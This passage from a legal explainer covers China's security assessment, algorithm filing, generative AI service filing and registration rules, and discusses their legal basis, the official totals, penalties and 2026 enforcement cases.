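The assessment also fits the service better, including training data, the handling of users in crisis, users' ages and how long they use the service, and the protection of minors and older people. The December draft tied the assessment to "relevant state provisions", but the final Article 22 omits the phrase. Reports go to the provincial CAC office, which shares them with other departments and reviews them every year.

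The measures supplement the older rules, as Latham & Watkins point out, so a companion chatbot may also need an Article 17 assessment. Their thresholds do not apply to Article 17. A general chatbot with two million users does not meet the article's condition merely because of its size, and a small service may still meet it.

### The draft revision of July 2026

The assessment duty may soon have a firmer legal basis. On 3 July 2026 the CAC published a full draft revision of the Internet Information Service Management Measures, an administrative regulation in force since 2000. This was the second public consultation on the revision, according to the CAC's notice (2026), and it ran until 2 August. Only the State Council can adopt the draft.

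The revision would expand the regulation from 27 articles to 94, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026). It would also add a section on "intelligent information services", which 第一财经 describes as covering internet information services that use AI.

CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) reports a draft provision that would require providers of internet information services with public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity to carry out a security assessment in accordance with relevant state provisions. The wording is almost the same as Article 17's, but it applies to internet services in general.

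The Interim Measures do not identify a higher-ranking legal basis for the security assessment. The provision would largely supply one if the State Council adopts it. The 2018 Assessment Provisions cite the existing regulation as part of their basis, but the revision would state the assessment duty expressly. CCTV News reports no equivalent provision for algorithm filing.

The revision would not clarify what the duty requires, since the reported wording repeats both the condition and the reference to "relevant state provisions". It would not necessarily make the model tests binding either, because Article 10 of the draft requires internet services to meet mandatory national standards, and GB/T 45654-2025 is only a recommended standard.

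## Algorithm filing, generative AI filing and registration

Besides the security assessment, Article 17 requires providers that meet its condition to file their algorithms under the 2022 Algorithm Provisions. Officials have since added two procedures that the article does not mention: a filing for the generative AI service as a whole, and a registration for applications that call a model someone else has filed. People often call all three "filing", although they differ in what officials check and when.

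### Algorithm filing

Article 2 of the 2022 Algorithm Provisions, as translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, covers "generative or synthetic–type" technology as well as personalized feeds, rankings, search filters and dispatching systems. The text can therefore be read fairly easily to include chatbots.

Under Article 24, a provider whose service meets the condition has 10 working days from the start of the service to file through the CAC's online system. It submits:

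- its name, the form of the service and the field of application
- the type of algorithm
- a self-assessment report on the algorithm
- the information it proposes to make public

The self-assessment report is part of the filing and does not replace the security assessment. The online system requires more than Article 24 lists. According to the Guangzhou guide, a company first files information about itself, including a letter of commitment and an account of how it handles algorithm security, and can file the algorithm only after officials accept that information.

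Article 25 then requires the national or provincial CAC office to act within 30 working days. If the materials are complete, the office must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. If they are incomplete, it must refuse the filing and explain why. The article lists no other ground for refusal. Xie and Zhao reported in August 2023 that the procedure usually took two to three months in practice because officials often asked companies to supplement their materials.

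Article 26 requires the provider to display the filing number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information. The provider has 10 working days to update the filing if the information changes and 20 working days to cancel it if the service ends.

The 2022 rules on deep synthesis extend algorithm filing to "technical supporters", companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. Xie and Zhao conclude that both the company running an app and the company supplying its model have to file. The first list of deep synthesis algorithms, in June 2023, had 41 entries. The total had reached 940 by April 2024, according to Liu (2025) in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*.

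### The two procedures that practice added

A generative AI service filing involves an examination of the service and its model, and goes through a provincial CAC office to the national CAC. Local CAC offices handle registration, which is for applications or functions that directly call a filed model's capabilities. The CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), describes service filing as work done under the Interim Measures but does not cite an article.

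| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI service filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | An algorithm used in a service | A generative AI service, with its model | An application or function that directly calls a filed model |
| Where the procedure is set out | Articles 24 to 26 of the 2022 Algorithm Provisions | Official notices and local guides | Official notices and local guides |
| Who decides | National or provincial CAC office | National CAC, after provincial review | Local CAC office |
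| What officials check | Whether the materials are complete | Documents and the model's behaviour | Documents and the application, with access to test accounts |
| Timing | Within 10 working days after the service starts | Before launch, in practice | Before launch, in practice |
| Result | Algorithm filing number | Service filing number | Launch number |

The timing in the last two columns comes from practice. *企业AI备案了吗？* (Zhu and Lü, 2026), written by two lawyers at Jincheng Tongda, treats both procedures as pre-launch duties, and the Guangzhou guide calls the application paper a "launch filing form".

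### A company launching its own model

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained a model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot. On the Guangzhou guide's account, it would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It contacts the provincial CAC office and obtains the filing form.
2. It assesses the service and prepares its documents: the form, the security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the data labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also sets up test accounts, some with additional content filters and some without.
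3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the result is unsatisfactory, the company has to revise the documents or adjust the model and resubmit.
4. The provincial office sends the application to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and conducts its own technical review. A company that fails at this stage has to file again.
5. If the company passes, it receives a number, and the CAC adds the service to its public list.

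The accounts without filters let officials see what the model produces on its own. The guide gives no deadline for either review, so the company cannot tell from it when it can launch.

The company also needs an algorithm filing, which is made on a separate website and gets its own number. The guide does not make either filing a condition of the other. As Article 24 is written, the company could launch the chatbot first and file the algorithm within 10 working days. But it may need the algorithm filing earlier to distribute an app, because several app stores ask for one.

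### An app calling that model

Suppose a second company builds a travel app that sends users' questions to the chatbot's model through a programming interface. If the model's owner has completed the service filing, the travel company can register with its local CAC office. If not, it cannot register, because registration is only for applications that call a filed model. It would have to wait, choose another model or go through the service filing itself.

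A company may also have to file, rather than register, if it changes the model. Zhu and Lü say that writing prompts, arranging workflows or connecting a database of travel information normally leaves an app on the registration route, but that substantial training or structural changes may require filing. No public rule sets the amount of fine-tuning that requires filing, so Zhu and Lü would look at whether the model's weights have changed, whether its abilities have changed substantially, and who controls the model and answers for its output.

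The Guangzhou guide says that applicants for registration do not have to submit a security assessment report, but this does not remove the duty under Article 17 to carry out the assessment. The police cybersecurity bureau said on 6 December 2026 that an app serving the public must independently complete both registration and a security assessment, according to 每经网's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). The travel company would therefore be unwise to rely on the guide alone.

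Registration does not replace algorithm filing either, so the travel company may need both. Once the app is live, the CAC's notice requires the company to identify the filed or registered service it uses, giving the model's name and its filing or launch number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Users can then look up the model.

### The official totals

The CAC publishes running totals for service filing and registration. They do not include algorithm filings.

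| Date | Services filed | Applications or functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The year-end figures are from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), the April figures are from Zhu and Lü, and the June figures are from 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

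Registrations more than doubled in ten months, while filings rose by about two thirds. Most of the growth in registrations came late in that period: 68 applications completed the procedure in May and June, compared with 224 in September and October. A national enforcement campaign that began in April, with missing filings and registrations among its first targets, may have pushed app makers to register, but the CAC gives no reason for the increase. The totals also do not show how many services should have filed but did not.

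### Is filing really a permit?

The wording of the rules suggests that filing is not a permit. Article 17 of the Interim Measures uses *bei'an*, the ordinary term for putting something on record with an authority. Article 23 covers permits separately. Providers must obtain one where "laws and administrative regulations" require it, in AGORA's translation. The drafters therefore knew how to refer to a permit, and they left it to higher-ranking instruments to create one.

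Article 2 of the Administrative Licensing Law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国行政许可法* (2019), defines a permit as an act by which an administrative body, on application and after examining the matter according to law, allows someone to engage in a particular activity. Algorithm filing as set out in the 2022 Algorithm Provisions does not meet this definition. The provider may already be running its service when it files, and officials check only whether the materials are complete. The provisions do not require it to suspend the service while it waits.

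Chinese scholars nevertheless disagree about algorithm filing. Liu sets out four positions:

- **Permit:** filing is a condition of entering the market, whatever its name.
- **Confirmation:** the state officially recognizes that the provider has met the requirements, and others can rely on this.
- **Notification:** the provider gives the authorities information, which they must accept if it is in order.
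- **Factual act:** officials collect and publish information to support later supervision, without directly changing anyone's rights or duties.

Liu prefers the last view. He rejects the permit view because filing mainly gathers information, and the confirmation view because a review of form has no external legal effect. He thinks filing is more than notification, since it also helps officials supervise algorithms and trace problems. This is a reasonable account of Articles 24 and 25 as written, but his proposals do not fit it well. He wants strict review and "hard" approval before launch, and says the two articles support such a preliminary procedure. But Article 24 sets the filing deadline after launch, and prior approval would be much closer to a permit, which he says filing is not.

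The case for calling generative AI service filing a permit is much stronger. The company applies, officials examine its documents and test its model, and the company gets a number only if it passes. It remains uncertain whether the number gives the company permission to operate. No provision of the Interim Measures expressly forbids launching without one, but officials treat filing as a precondition for launching. In its December statement, the police bureau called filing an "access procedure" (*zhunru chengxu*) and "not proof of safety".

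That statement is good evidence of how one of the bodies that issued the Interim Measures understands the system, but it does not settle the legal question. The bureau was mainly warning companies that an underlying model's filing does not exempt their own app. It did not discuss the Administrative Licensing Law, and the CAC, not the police, runs the filing.

The classification matters because departmental rules cannot create permits. Chapter 2 of the Administrative Licensing Law gives that power to the national legislature, the State Council and, within limits, local legislatures and provincial governments. Departmental rules may only set out how to apply a permit that a higher-ranking instrument has already created. 商务部's *市场准入负面清单（2019年版）* (2019), a national list of restrictions on market entry, made a similar distinction. With a few marked exceptions, the access measures it listed had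 to be based on laws, State Council acts or local regulations, and it excluded measures of the "filing type", including registration. By calling filing an access procedure, the police bureau put it in the category that needs the stronger legal basis.

Article 17 requires a security assessment, and officials could argue that the tests merely check it. However, the 2018 Assessment Provisions do not make a provider wait for approval. Article 25 of the 2022 Algorithm Provisions requires officials to accept complete materials and does not allow them to refuse a filing because a model gave bad answers. The service filing therefore functions as a permit without a clear basis in either instrument.

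Treating the filing as a permit would also give applicants more protection. Under Article 5 of the Administrative Licensing Law, officials may not base a permit on unpublished rules, and the law also covers time limits and hearings. A company whose model failed a technical test could then demand to see the published standard. Calling the procedure a filing avoids these requirements, but any duty in a departmental rule still needs a higher-ranking legal basis.

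### The penalties

The penalty depends on which duty a provider has broken.

| Breach | First response | If the provider refuses to correct it, or the case is serious |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to file or update an algorithm, or to display its number | Warning or public criticism, and an order to correct | Suspension of information updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Obtaining an algorithm filing with false materials | Cancellation of the filing, with a warning or public criticism | The same suspension and fine |
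| Failing to carry out the 2018 assessment | A notice to carry it out | A public risk warning and inspections, if the provider refuses |
| Breaching the Interim Measures, where no law or administrative regulation sets a penalty | Warning, public criticism or an order to correct | Suspension of the service |

The first two rows come from Articles 31 and 33 of the 2022 Algorithm Provisions. Under them, a generative AI provider that fails to file can still face a fine of the same amount as the one the drafters removed from the Interim Measures. Where no law or administrative regulation sets a penalty, officials first issue a warning or criticism and an order to correct. They impose the fine only if the provider refuses or the circumstances are grave.

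A company that has filed its algorithm but skipped the generative AI service filing is harder to fine. Article 31 sets penalties for breaches of Article 24, which concerns only algorithm filing. Regulators would have to rely on Article 21 of the Interim Measures and treat the service filing as part of what Article 17 requires. Article 21 contains no fine of its own, but it allows regulators to suspend the service, which may cost a company far more than 100,000 yuan.

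The 2022 text does not directly impose a fine for a missing security assessment either. Article 27 repeats the duty to assess, but Article 32 leaves the penalty to other laws, regulations and rules.

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Article 21 of the Interim Measures relies on this law, among other statutes, for penalties. The amended law's new article on AI supports research and calls for stronger risk monitoring and supervision, but does not require providers to file generative AI services. Regulators can still fine a provider under the law for other failings, such as leaving its systems open to attack.

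### Enforcement in 2026

Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) lists ten cases that the CAC published on 15 September 2026, two of which are relevant here. In one, a technology company in Jiangsu ran two "API relay station" websites, which offered chat and question answering by calling several companies' models. The company had not carried out the required security assessment. The local CAC office cited the Interim Measures and the 2018 Assessment Provisions, issued a warning, and ordered the company to correct the problem and deal strictly with those responsible.

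This case shows that an app that calls other companies' models still needs the assessment. It also shows that the penalty can be mild. By comparison, regulators imposed fines under the Cybersecurity Law and other rules in the first four cases on the same list, which involved poor network or data security.

The other case ended more severely, with regulators ordering a Sichuan company's WeChat mini-program to be taken offline. The company had offered AI chat and image generation through it without labeling generated content as required and without meeting the assessment requirements. Because there were two violations, the case does not show that a missing assessment alone would have led to removal.

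Neither case was based on a missing filing or registration. Zhu and Lü describe one that was, in which a local CAC office told a company that its app needed filing or registration even though the app called a filed model. They do not name the company or the office or give a date, so this is weaker evidence.

The national campaign reached many more products. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that by early July authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. That figure also covers other violations, such as weak content review, poisoned data and missing labels. The CAC does not say how many products lacked a filing or registration. During the campaign, Huawei added a check for generative AI service filing to its app store review, which can keep an unfiled app off the store before any regulator acts.

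Companies also face inspection after filing. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, providers must explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical support. The police have separate inspection rules, which they replaced on 1 October 2026. The new rules cover the network, data and information security duties of network operators and of data and personal information processors (Mok, *Measures for Monitoring Inspections by Public Security Authorities of Cyberspace Security*, 2026). The police can inspect online, remotely or on site, and can use penetration testing where applicable (USITO, *MPS Released Measures for Cyberspace Security Supervision and Inspection*, 2026).

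In its December statement, the police bureau reported some results of inspections of filed and registered models and services during 2026. Most operators had concentrated on reducing wrong output and lacked verifiable controls over how people used the output and where data went. The bureau also warned that a written policy may count as evidence of poor management if the company cannot prove it has followed it.
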